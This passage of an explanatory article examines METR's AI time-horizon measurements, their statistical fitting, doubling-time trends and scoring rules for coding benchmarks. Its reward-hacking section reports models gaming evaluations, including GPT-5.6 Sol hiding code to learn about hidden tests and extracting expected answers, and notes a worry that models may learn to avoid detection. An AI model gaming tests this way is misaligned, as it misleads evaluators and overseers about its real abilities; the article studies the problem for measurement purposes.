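Barry found that failures on very easy tasks have a surprisingly large effect on the fitted curve, which is chosen to maximise the likelihood of the model's results. If the curve gives a model a 50% chance on a task and the model fails, the likelihood halves. If the curve gives a 99.9% chance and the model fails, the likelihood falls by a factor of a thousand, about as much as for ten failures in a row at 50%. Models do occasionally fail trivial tasks, so the best fit is a shallower curve, with lower predicted success on easy tasks. This puts the 80% horizon too low. For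 a model near the limit of the suite, it also puts the 50% horizon too high, because there are no very long tasks to pull the far end of the curve down.

Barry showed this by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled.

METR had also mistakenly flattened the curves. Its software penalized steep curves, a common way to keep estimates from becoming extreme, but the penalty was too strong. METR corrected this on 3 March 2026, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The published pairs for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 date from before the correction, so their real curves are probably a little steeper than the table shows.

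Barry then tried about ten other ways to fit the data. Some capped the predicted success rate at 99.5%, so that failing an easy task affected the fit less. Another used a *Weibull curve*, which assumes that failure can happen at any moment during a task and generalises the constant failure rate in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* Others used no formula and averaged the success rates of tasks of similar length. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable methods gave estimates that differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and about 2 for the 80% horizon.

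He also checked which method best predicts results it was not fitted to. For each model, he left out one family of tasks, fitted the curve to the rest, and compared its predictions with the model's actual results on that family. A logistic curve with the same steepness for every model predicted best. Estimating a separate steepness for each model, as METR does, apparently adds more noise than information.

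The table below shows the effects of several changes on Opus 4.6. The figures marked "about" in the last three rows are calculated from the percentage changes Barry reports.

| Analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min |
| Treating every task under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 h | over 2 h |
| Using one steepness for all models | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min |
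| Using only private tasks | 7 h 11 min | about 50 min |
| Correcting for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |

Most of these changes lower the 50% horizon, and all the results fall between 5 and 66 hours. So the standard figure of 12 hours is probably too high, though not by enough to fall outside METR's own interval. When Barry corrected for errors in task lengths, the 50% horizons from several curves moved closer together, to between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes, but he warns against relying on these numbers.

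A few tasks can change a model's horizon a lot, as the row on private tasks shows. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, so a model could have seen them in training. Leaving them out changes most models' 50% horizons by no more than 10%, but cuts Opus 4.6's by 40%. Almost all of the difference comes from RE-Bench, which has only five tasks. On one of them, Opus 4.5 never succeeded and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 is also especially good at other optimisation tasks, so Barry thinks its high RE-Bench scores are legitimate. But if METR had chosen five other research problems, it might have published a horizon of seven hours instead of twelve.

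Nguyen and Fithian reached the same conclusion about steepness in October 2026. A shared steepness predicted outcomes better than METR's method on 11 of their 12 measures of accuracy. Their own statistical models did better still by letting difficulty rise unevenly with human time. Most of this further improvement was for older AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, within the range where difficulty barely rises. For some of these AI models, the new horizons fell outside METR's original confidence intervals.

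Nguyen and Fithian also calculated a general ability score for each model without converting difficulty back into human time. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's horizons, and closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons were. This suggests that METR's method ranks models well and measures their progress sensibly, even where the minutes or hours it assigns them are wrong.

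The 80% horizons are more disputed. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* argues that they are wrong by about a factor of ten, far more than any of Barry's alternatives would imply. The disagreement is partly about how to treat tasks of the same length that differ in difficulty, which matters more at 80% than at 50%. Until someone resolves it, an 80% horizon is a rough guide at best.

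### The choice of scaffold

A time horizon depends on both the model and its scaffold, because a scaffold that handles the model's output badly can make it fail tasks it could otherwise solve. METR therefore tries each new model on a small separate set of tasks first. It chooses either one of its own scaffolds or a commercial product such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, and fixes any failures unrelated to the model's ability. After the main test, it checks that the model had a large enough token budget. A separate February 2026 study by Nikola Jurkovic, listed on METR's *Notes* page, measured horizons with Claude Code and Codex.

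Indirect evidence suggests that the technical set-up has a modest effect. In January 2026 METR moved to new software for running its tests and enlarged its suite at the same time. When METR (2026) recalculated the horizons of 14 models, the new figures were generally within the old confidence intervals. Those intervals are wide, so this rules out only a large effect. METR did not recalculate the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3, partly because they would have needed major changes to the scaffold, so the result provides little evidence about very old models.

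### Common misreadings

The hours in a five-hour horizon measure how long the people METR timed took, not how long an agent can work by itself. An agent usually needs fewer steps than a person, often writing in one go what a person would write in stages and looking up less. An agent that runs all night may still do badly on a task that would take a person an hour.

A model also fails some tasks shorter than its horizon. By the calculation above, Opus 4.5 would fail more than a quarter of one-hour tasks, although its horizon was nearly five hours. To keep failures to one in five, a company would have had to give it only tasks shorter than about half an hour, and METR's tasks are tidier than most of what a company would give it.

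Near its horizon, a model often succeeds consistently on some tasks and fails consistently on others, rather than having an even chance on each. In METR's results for GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a range that includes its horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same consistency across all the models. Of the sets of repeated runs, 83% ended in all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent and the chance of success depended only on task length.

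This limits how much a user can gain by trying again. If the model had a 50% chance on every task at the horizon, two attempts would produce at least one success 75% of the time. With GPT-5's pattern, assuming an even chance on the third of tasks with mixed results, the figure would be only about 58%, because a second attempt doesn't help on tasks the model always fails.

A time horizon applies only to single pieces of work. Solving a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems takes a person a thousand hours, but METR would count it as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each take one problem. METR's long tasks are ones that a team couldn't easily split up, such as debugging a complicated system in which every fix exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones would understand.

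## How the time horizon moved from 2019 to late 2026

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had a time horizon of about two seconds, according to a review on emptysqua.re of METR's paper. GPT-3 reached about nine seconds in 2020, and GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, reached about half a minute in 2022. By November 2026, GPT-6 Astra had a time horizon of about a working week.

The table lists METR's estimates for leading models since GPT-4. METR calculated the first six on the 228-task suite it introduced in January 2026, so they differ from the figures it originally published for those models.

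| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 min | 3 to 10 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
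| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 5 to 66 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 h | beyond the suite's reliable range |
| GPT-6 Astra | autumn 2026 | about a working week | rounded press figure |

The last two rows are much rougher than the others. The Decoder reports the figure for Mythos Preview, which is only a lower limit. The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which attributes it to the technology news site The Information.

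METR has revised several of these estimates, some of them twice. It first gave GPT-5 a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, then raised that to 3 hours 34 minutes using the new tasks. The March 2026 correction lowered the horizons of recent models, and Lee, writing in April, puts GPT-5 at three hours. Aigazine reported an initial horizon of about 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6, with an interval of 6 to 98 hours, and the correction lowered it to 12 hours. Two published horizons are therefore comparable only if they come from the same task suite and both date from before the March correction or both from after it.

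The horizon in the table grew unevenly. Between GPT-2 and GPT-4 it doubled about every seven months. GPT-4o came out 14 months after GPT-4, and its horizon was only a minute and a half longer. Over the next nine months the horizon grew twelvefold, reaching one hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it grew twelvefold again in the following year.

### Doubling times

To calculate a doubling time, METR takes the models that had the longest horizon when they came out, plots the logarithm of the horizon against the release date, and fits a straight line. A straight line on this plot means that the horizon grows by the same factor every month. The method does not force the points to fall on a line because, as Nguyen and Fithian note, release dates play no part in estimating the horizons. They criticize the estimates but do not challenge the exponential growth.

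For models released between early 2019 and March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted the growth in time horizon much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve whose doubling time keeps shrinking. METR does not fit a curve that levels off, because the data show no slowdown, and without one, tiny changes in the data would greatly change the predicted ceiling.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the first version of the paper by Kwa and colleagues, reported that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that the trend may have accelerated in 2024. Later estimates of the doubling time depend heavily on the starting year and the tasks. The next table gives METR's estimates in days, with 95% intervals where METR published them.

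| Models in the fit | Original suite (170 tasks) | January 2026 suite (228 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Released since 2019 | 196 (162 to 223) | 196, with old figures for the oldest models |
| Released since 2023 | 165 (129 to 211) | 131 (107 to 161) |
| Released since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

These differences in doubling time lead to large differences in growth over a year. A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows 3.6-fold in that time, compared with about sevenfold at 131 days and about seventeenfold at 89 days.

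The top row is almost no use for judging the effect of the new tasks, because METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 and carried over their old horizons. In the other two rows, moving to the new suite shortens the doubling time by about a fifth. Leaving out the models from 2023 shortens it by about a third on both suites. So most of the apparent speed-up is there even when the tasks stay the same. The comparison is imperfect because METR fitted the original trend to 17 record-setting models and the new one to 11.

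### What the new tasks changed

METR built the January suite by adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and revising 53 of the rest. It removed or revised tasks mostly because the description was confusing, the scoring contained errors, or the task was easy to pass without doing the intended work. It also changed the estimate of how long a person needs for 26 of the revised tasks.

METR changed its test software in the same month as its tasks, so it ran three models on the new tasks in both the old and new software to find out which change had shifted the horizons. In the old software, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes on the old tasks and 116 minutes on the new ones. Its horizon on the new tasks in the new software was 119 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon stayed within about a minute of 56 minutes in all three setups. The software mattered a little more on the old tasks, where GPT-4o and o3 both did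 significantly better in the old version, but METR attributes most of the changes to the tasks and to chance variation between runs.

The new tasks lowered the estimates for old models and raised those for new ones, which made the trend line steeper. The estimated horizons of the two GPT-4 versions that METR reran fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%. METR thinks the added tasks probably cover a slightly different range of difficulty because it chose them without rigid criteria.

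The estimated doubling time can change considerably with the task suite, even for the same two models. OpenAI released the later of the two GPT-4 versions in November 2023 and o1 in December 2024. On the original suite, their horizons were 8.5 and 39 minutes, which implies a doubling about every 180 days. On the newer suite, GPT-4's horizon drops to 3.6 minutes while o1's stays at about 40, and the doubling time becomes about 114 days.

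Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI barely rises as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes, which may explain why the old GPT-4 figures changed so easily. In this range, a small difference in measured ability becomes a large difference in minutes, so 3.6 and 8.5 minutes may describe almost the same ability. The same effect exaggerates the twelvefold growth between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, since most of that growth took place in this range.

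METR points out that its new doubling time since 2023, 131 days, lies within the old interval of 129 to 211 days. But that interval shows how much the estimate would vary if METR drew an entirely new set of tasks, and METR kept 102 tasks unchanged. Adding or revising the other 126 moved the estimate almost to the bottom of the interval, so the choice of tasks is a serious source of error for the trend as well as for individual horizons.

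### Saturation

METR enlarged its task suite partly because the best models were failing fewer and fewer of the tasks. It reported in February that most of the tasks used to estimate the original horizons took contractors eight hours or less. Doubling the number of tasks longer than eight hours narrowed the uncertainty at first, lowering the upper end of Opus 4.5's interval from 4.4 times its estimated horizon to 2.3 times.

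The improvement lasted only a few weeks. METR added Opus 4.6 to its chart on 20 February 2026, and even after the March correction, that model's interval runs from 5 to 66 hours, with the upper end 5.5 times the estimate. Opus 4.6 would be no better than Opus 4.5 at the bottom of that range and ahead of the figure now reported for GPT-6 Astra at the top. Comparing models partly cancels the errors they share, but the size of the gap between the two Claude models remains very unclear. Lee reports that David Rein of METR publicly urged people to take the warning about noise literally.

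Claude Mythos Preview exceeded the range that METR's tasks can measure well. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer. Among five tasks, a third success moves the success rate from 40% to 60%, across the 50% line. The shorter tasks also affect the estimate, but the model fails few of them, so they give little information about where its success rate drops to 50%. METR published a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" instead of a single estimate.

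The estimate for the next OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was no clearer. In June, METR (2026) estimated its horizon at 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours, but the estimate rises above 270 hours if runs in which the model cheated count as successes.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus argues that the talk of a broken benchmark is overdone, because Mythos exhausted the suite only at the arbitrary level of 50% success, and plenty of room remains at 80% and even more at 95%. He is right that the suite has many tasks around the length of an 80% horizon, which was little more than an hour for Opus 4.6. But the 80% horizon is more sensitive than the 50% horizon to the shape of the fitted curve, so METR would need a better way of fitting the short tasks before it could use the 80% horizon to compare the newest models.

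METR's chart also leaves out some of the best models. By August 2026, METR had published no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and it warns that it lacks the capacity to test every notable release. Some of the chart's apparent jumps may therefore only reflect when METR happened to test a strong model.

### The November 2026 update

 

On 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues published a new version of the chart. Its title describes capabilities as "improving rapidly" and "getting harder to measure". The update added much longer tasks, which raised the maximum task length the chart can measure. According to Faisal, the length of tasks the best models can complete is still doubling, about every 3.6 months.

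That is a doubling time of roughly 110 days, or tenfold growth in a year. The chart that METR published in March 2025 showed a doubling time of seven months. Newsroom America gives the "original" figure as four months, which makes the pace look almost unchanged. Four months is close to the later figure of 131 days, for models released since 2023 on the January suite. The new figure lies inside the interval around those 131 days and is longer than the 89 days for models released since 2024, so it is not evidence of a further acceleration.

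The lengths of the new tasks are harder to establish than those of the old ones. If METR wanted three successful attempts at a 40-hour task, paid $100 an hour, and saw half of the attempts fail, as happened with its earlier long tasks, it would need six people for a week each. That would cost about $24,000 per task before bonuses. Estimates are much cheaper, but if the new ones are no more accurate than METR's earlier ones, a task listed at 40 hours could plausibly take 10 hours or 160. An average over many tasks is more accurate, as long as the errors don't all point in the same direction.

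The horizon of about a week also applies only to tasks whose results software can check. The models did worse than people on the update's open-ended tasks, which depend on judgement.

### Did growth speed up?

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of one hour in February 2025. If the old trend of doubling every seven months had continued, the horizon would have doubled three times by November 2026 and reached eight hours. The reported figure for GPT-6 Astra is about 40 hours, five times as long. Even starting from the top of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's interval, 1 hour 46 minutes, the old trend would have reached only about 14 hours.

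Random noise is unlikely to produce a gap that large, but a consistent error in the longest task lengths could produce part of it. In METR's March note, Alexander Barry tested for this by treating every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task. The horizons of recent models fell by only 10% to 15%, and some stayed above eight hours, so a few tasks with greatly overestimated lengths cannot explain these horizons. His test covered the January suite but not the longer tasks that METR added in November. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis also supports the trend, as it changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

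It is harder to say when the faster growth began. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days so far in 2025, compared with a historical 210. He concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than before, but without very large jumps, even though companies had greatly expanded one kind of training. His 2024 figure is close to the 180-day doubling time between GPT-4 and o1 on the original suite, but growth that year would look much faster on the newer suite. The evidence from 2025 onwards is better because the 2024 models were moving through the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, while later models were above it.

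Opus 4.6 is the pivotal model for any claim about 2026. Lee notes that its horizon was twice that of GPT-5.2, which had come out only two months earlier, and that nobody can tell whether the apparent acceleration is real or a statistical artifact. The later figure for GPT-6 Astra allows a rough check:

| Horizon used for Opus 4.6 | Doubling time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6 | Doubling time, Opus 4.6 to GPT-6 Astra |
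|---|---|---|
| 11 h 59 min (METR's standard method) | about 3.2 months | about 4 months |
| 7 h 38 min (corrected for errors in task lengths) | about 3.9 months | about 3 months |

These calculations assume a 40-hour working week and a seven-month gap between the releases of Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra. Growth slowed slightly during 2026 using METR's standard figure, but sped up slightly using Barry's corrected figure. The horizons therefore support a faster pace since early 2025, with the horizon doubling every three to four months, but it is unclear from them whether that pace changed again in 2026.

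The Epoch Capabilities Index provides other evidence for a recent acceleration. It combines results from many benchmarks into one score and does not use human working times, so errors in METR's task lengths cannot affect it. METR's investigation of Anthropic in autumn 2026 used Anthropic's own version of the index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

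This result covers only one company and includes unreleased models. In May, Marcus noted that Mythos Preview was close to the existing trend on the public index. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could support a different account, in which capabilities jumped once at Mythos and the rate of progress otherwise stayed the same. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he argues that Anthropic's internal models rule that account out.

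## What counts as success

Every time horizon depends on a rule for which runs count as successes. Applying a stricter rule to the same runs lowers the success curve and shortens the horizon. The effect tends to be larger on big tasks because they have more requirements for an agent to miss.

### Code review by maintainers

Anyone can propose a change to an open-source project by submitting a patch as a *pull request*. The project's *maintainers*, the developers responsible for the code, review the patch and decide whether to *merge* it into the project. SWE-bench uses tests instead of this review. To find out how much difference that makes, METR (2026) asked maintainers to review patches that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified.

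METR recruited two maintainers of scikit-learn, one of the documentation tool Sphinx and one of the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 agent-written patches for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest of them Claude Sonnet 4.5. A maintainer either accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave the main reason for any rejection. METR did not tell the maintainers which patches came from people. In the main analysis, METR counted any patch that failed the tests as rejected.

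Maintainers are not perfectly consistent reviewers, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had previously merged. They accepted only 68% of these, so METR divides each model's merge rate by 68%. For example, a model whose patches the maintainers would merge on 34% of tasks gets an adjusted score of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have merged only about half of the agents' test-passing patches. On average, the models' adjusted merge rate was 24 percentage points below their test pass rate. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. The models' success rates were still roughly half their test pass rates when METR used a more lenient standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard.

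Some of the rejected patches worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke something elsewhere in the code, or passed the tests without fixing the reported problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of its patches passed the tests without fixing the problem. Claude Opus 4 failed fewer tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but most of the gain was in patches that maintainers rejected for code quality alone, so its merge rate hardly rose.

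METR also calculated time horizons from the tests and from the maintainers' decisions, using the benchmark's estimated task lengths:

| Model | 50% horizon by tests | 50% horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 min | 8 min |

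GPT-5 has the second-longest horizon by the tests, but by the maintainers' decisions it is level with the oldest model, because its code quality was much weaker than that of the Claude models. The exact minutes are unreliable because METR had to extrapolate from SWE-bench tasks, which cover a narrow range of lengths. The calculation also appears to use the maintainers' decisions without adjusting for human patches, which would make the gap look bigger. METR is still confident that the tests greatly overstate the horizon. It found only weak evidence that models are also improving more slowly by the maintainers' standard, and that evidence nearly disappeared when METR included only the models that were the best at their release.

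METR warns against reading the result as a limit on what the models can do. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a pull request after review. METR thinks that better prompts could fix many of the quality problems. The maintainers also lacked the automatic style checks and tests they usually rely on, and they may have recognised some of the old human patches, which could have counted against the agents. But METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which helped the agents. The models are also more than a year old. The study does show that a score of 60% on SWE-bench Verified does not mean that an agent can resolve 60% of a project's issues unaided.

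Tests can be too strict as well as too lenient. OpenAI explains that developers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, so a different but valid solution may fail them. METR had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected patch on only one issue. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found far more faulty tests, but it covered only tasks that one of the company's models kept failing, where faults are most likely. METR did not choose its 31 patches at random either, so the true rate for the whole benchmark is uncertain.

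### Building review into the score

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has tried to include maintainers' standards in the score. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes 150 tasks that maintainers wrote for their own projects, spending more than 40 hours on each. They listed the criteria a patch should meet and marked some as *blockers*, meaning they would refuse to merge a patch that failed one. Automatic tests check some criteria, and a language model judges others, such as readability.

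In one task, from a tool called jsonschema, the agent has to write a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that prints warnings, and use it everywhere the program issues one. When a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, so a test of the output would pass. But if a developer later changed `LOG_WARNING()` to send warnings somewhere else, only the first line of each multi-line warning would go there. The maintainers made this a blocker, and the patch scored zero.

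FrontierCode also uses a language model to avoid rejecting valid solutions. If a patch works but uses a different function name from the reference answer, the model adapts the tests to fit. This could have prevented a correct solution to the pylint task in SWE-bench Verified from being rejected, since that task's hidden tests required a name that the request never mentioned. But the score then depends on how well the model edits the tests. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer scoring errors than on SWE-Bench Pro, though Cognition, which sells a coding agent, has a commercial interest in a benchmark that makes code quality look important.

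In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks and stricter criteria. The reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines on average than those in the previous version. Claude Opus 5.5's score fell from 54.6% on the previous version to 45.5%, GPT-6 Astra's from 53.3% to 42.8%, and Gemini 4 Argon's from 47.5% to 26.3%. Cognition also changed the criteria and the mix of projects, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from task size alone.

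### All-or-nothing scoring and partial credit

SWE-bench uses *all-or-nothing scoring*, in which a run succeeds only if it passes every test. The alternative is *partial credit*, which scores a run by the share of requirements it meets. The two rules can give very different scores for the same work.

Suppose the manager of an online shop asks for a page where customers can download their invoices, and lists ten requirements, such as that the totals must be right, refunds must appear, and only the customer who placed an order may open its invoice. An agent has a 95% chance of meeting each requirement, independently of the others. It scores 95% on average with partial credit, but all-or-nothing scoring requires it to meet all ten, and the probability of that is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%.

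Partial credit stays at 95% however many requirements the task has, while the all-or-nothing score keeps falling:

| Requirements in the task | All-or-nothing score at 95% per requirement | All-or-nothing score at 99% per requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% |

Under all-or-nothing scoring, an agent's success rate can fall as tasks grow, even if it handles each part of a large task as well as it handles a small one. The scoring rule also affects how fast progress looks. When an agent improves from 95% to 99% per requirement, it gains only four points of partial credit, but under all-or-nothing scoring, the largest task it finishes at least half the time grows from 13 requirements to 68.

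Requirements in real software are rarely independent. An agent that misunderstands how the shop stores its orders may get the totals, the refunds and the dates wrong together. When failures cluster like this, more runs have no failures at all, which raises the all-or-nothing score. With ten requirements at 95% each, that score could be anywhere from 50%, if no run ever missed more than one requirement, to 95%, if a run that missed one always missed all ten. On the Alibaba benchmark, GPT-6 Astra averaged 69.9% per requirement. If every task had ten independent requirements, it would have fully completed less than 3% of the tasks. It completed 26.4%, so either its failures cluster in certain tasks or the tasks have only a few requirements each.

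Partial credit can hide a disastrous mistake. An invoice page that lets every customer read everyone else's invoices still meets nine of the ten requirements, the same as a page with the wrong logo. FrontierCode avoids this by combining the two rules. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other patch scores the weighted share of criteria it meets. If three of the ten invoice requirements were blockers and all ten had equal weight, the agent's average score would be about 83%. The score depends on which requirements someone decides are blockers.

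### Reward hacking

*Reward hacking* is passing the scoring check without doing the intended work. The term comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by giving it a numerical reward for good results. AI companies often base the reward on something easy to check, such as whether code passes its tests, and training then reinforces any behaviour that passes them. For example, if the tests for a sorting function use three lists, an agent that finds the tests could write code that returns the three expected answers and can't sort anything else.

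It is not always obvious what counts as a hack. An agent may usually look things up online, as a developer would, but one that finds the project's own fix there has not solved the problem. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the benchmark permits ordinary internet use but gives a run zero if it consulted a source containing the solution.

For its own tasks, METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. Language models, keyword searches and METR's staff flag suspicious runs. Several people then review the flagged runs, and METR normally counts confirmed cheating as failure. Undetected cheating still counts as success and lengthens the horizon.

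This rule had a modest effect until June 2026, when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

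| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 h | 5 to 40 h |
| Leave them out | 71 h | 13 to 11,400 h |
| Count them as successes | over 270 h | not given |

The longest estimate is at least 24 times the shortest. By contrast, different reasonable ways of fitting a curve to Claude Opus 4.6's results changed its 50% horizon by a factor of only about 1.5. The choice of rule also changes the model's rank. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is roughly level with Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, the model would be far ahead of both.

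METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model could not have done the work in any of those runs, though it may only have taken a shortcut. Counting it as success assumes the model always could have, and gives a horizon far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure. Leaving the runs out leaves METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, and the upper end of the estimate's interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. It also introduces a bias if the model cheats mostly when it is stuck, because the remaining runs would then overstate its success rate.

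METR instead judged the model from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models on software and research tasks. This judgement is sensible, but it can't be used as evidence for the trend because it partly relies on it. It also relies on scores that OpenAI supplied for its own model, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report. METR says this changed none of its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information.

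METR believes that the wording of the tasks and the scaffold's prompts also affects how often a model cheats, so its horizon may depend partly on how firmly the instructions forbid shortcuts.

Some newer models seem to cheat much less. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports a December test by the AI security company Gray Swan, which used 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of reward hacking, at 0.8%, compared with 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These scenarios differ from METR's tasks, so the rates can't be used to correct a horizon, but they suggest that how cheating is scored will matter far more for some companies' models than for others. METR also warned in June that a fall in visible misbehaviour could mean that models had learned to avoid detection.

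### Choosing a rule for the purpose

Partial credit is a reasonable measure for a research prototype. A scientist testing whether an idea is worth pursuing may throw the code away within a week, so untidy code hardly matters and a missing feature may not either. Cheating matters a great deal, however, because a program that produces the expected numbers without doing the calculation could convince the scientist of an effect that doesn't exist.

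Code that people will maintain for years needs a stricter rule, since later changes build on it. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) compares how an agent does the same task starting from code with the developers' earlier changes and from code with its own earlier changes. One task involved a library that reads schedules for recurring jobs. The developers had defined certain names for the whole file, and code they added later relied on them. The agent's earlier version did not define those names in the same way. When the agent later had to make the library accept Sunday as the end of a range of weekdays, it succeeded with the developers' version. With its own version, 8 of 10 tests failed because of undefined names in code unrelated to the task. The agent ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the case is weak evidence of how often the strongest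 models would leave such a problem behind.

A merged pull request shows that a project accepted a change, but it can be weak evidence that the change works. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined real pull requests meant to make software faster. Only one in nine of the agents' fixes included a test of the performance improvement, and in most of the merged fixes that came with tests, those tests also passed on the old, slow code. To address this problem, FrontierCode requires an agent's new tests to fail on the original code.

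Merge rates also depend on who has permission to merge. Projects merged 41% of the agents' performance fixes and 80% of those written by people, but most of this difference seems to come from people merging their own changes. The share merged by someone other than the author was 39% for agents and 35% for people. The difference in overall merge rates is therefore weak evidence of whose code was better.

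A company that wants to run agents without supervision needs all-or-nothing scoring on essential requirements, and it should count cheating as failure because nobody will be there to notice it. If a developer will check and finish the work, a patch that is 80% complete may still save time, depending on how long it takes to find the missing 20%. The 50% horizon is a poor guide in either case, because it counts nearly finished work as failure and doesn't penalize dangerous mistakes more than other failures.

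Counting cheating as failure can falsely reassure a safety evaluator who wants to know what a model could do in the worst case. A model that cheats on a 20-hour task might have been able to do it honestly, and the ability to get around restrictions can itself be worrying. The evaluator therefore needs results under more than one rule for scoring cheating, as METR published for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The choice of success rule affects forecasters' estimates of the doubling time because a stricter rule doesn't shorten every model's horizon by the same proportion. Requiring a maintainer's approval halved the horizon of Claude 3.5 Sonnet but cut GPT-5's to about a twentieth. The horizon therefore grew nearly tenfold between those two models when measured by the tests, but hardly at all when measured by the maintainers' decisions.

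## Results on projects that take days or many steps

Until November 2026, METR's suite had only a few tasks of 16 hours or more. That year, other groups built benchmarks from much larger projects to find work that the best agents still fail. Most of these benchmarks use all-or-nothing scoring, which lowers scores on projects with hundreds of requirements.

### One large assignment

The 20 projects in SWE-Marathon include translations of large programs as well as the C compiler and the copy of Slack. One task is to translate into Rust a 70,000-line Java program that draws network diagrams, and about 560 tests compare the output of the two versions byte by byte. Another task, which has about 3,600 tests, is to translate Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines, from Go into Rust. On most tasks the agent can run some tests while it works, but stricter hidden tests decide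 the result.

Desai and colleagues ran 13 combinations of model and scaffold five times on every task, and none passed more than 30% of its runs. The agents had between 2 and 10 hours per task and did not know the limit. The researchers classified 526 failed runs from ten of the tasks and found that 31% had run out of time. The low scores therefore partly measure speed, and the same agents might finish more tasks if they had a week for each.

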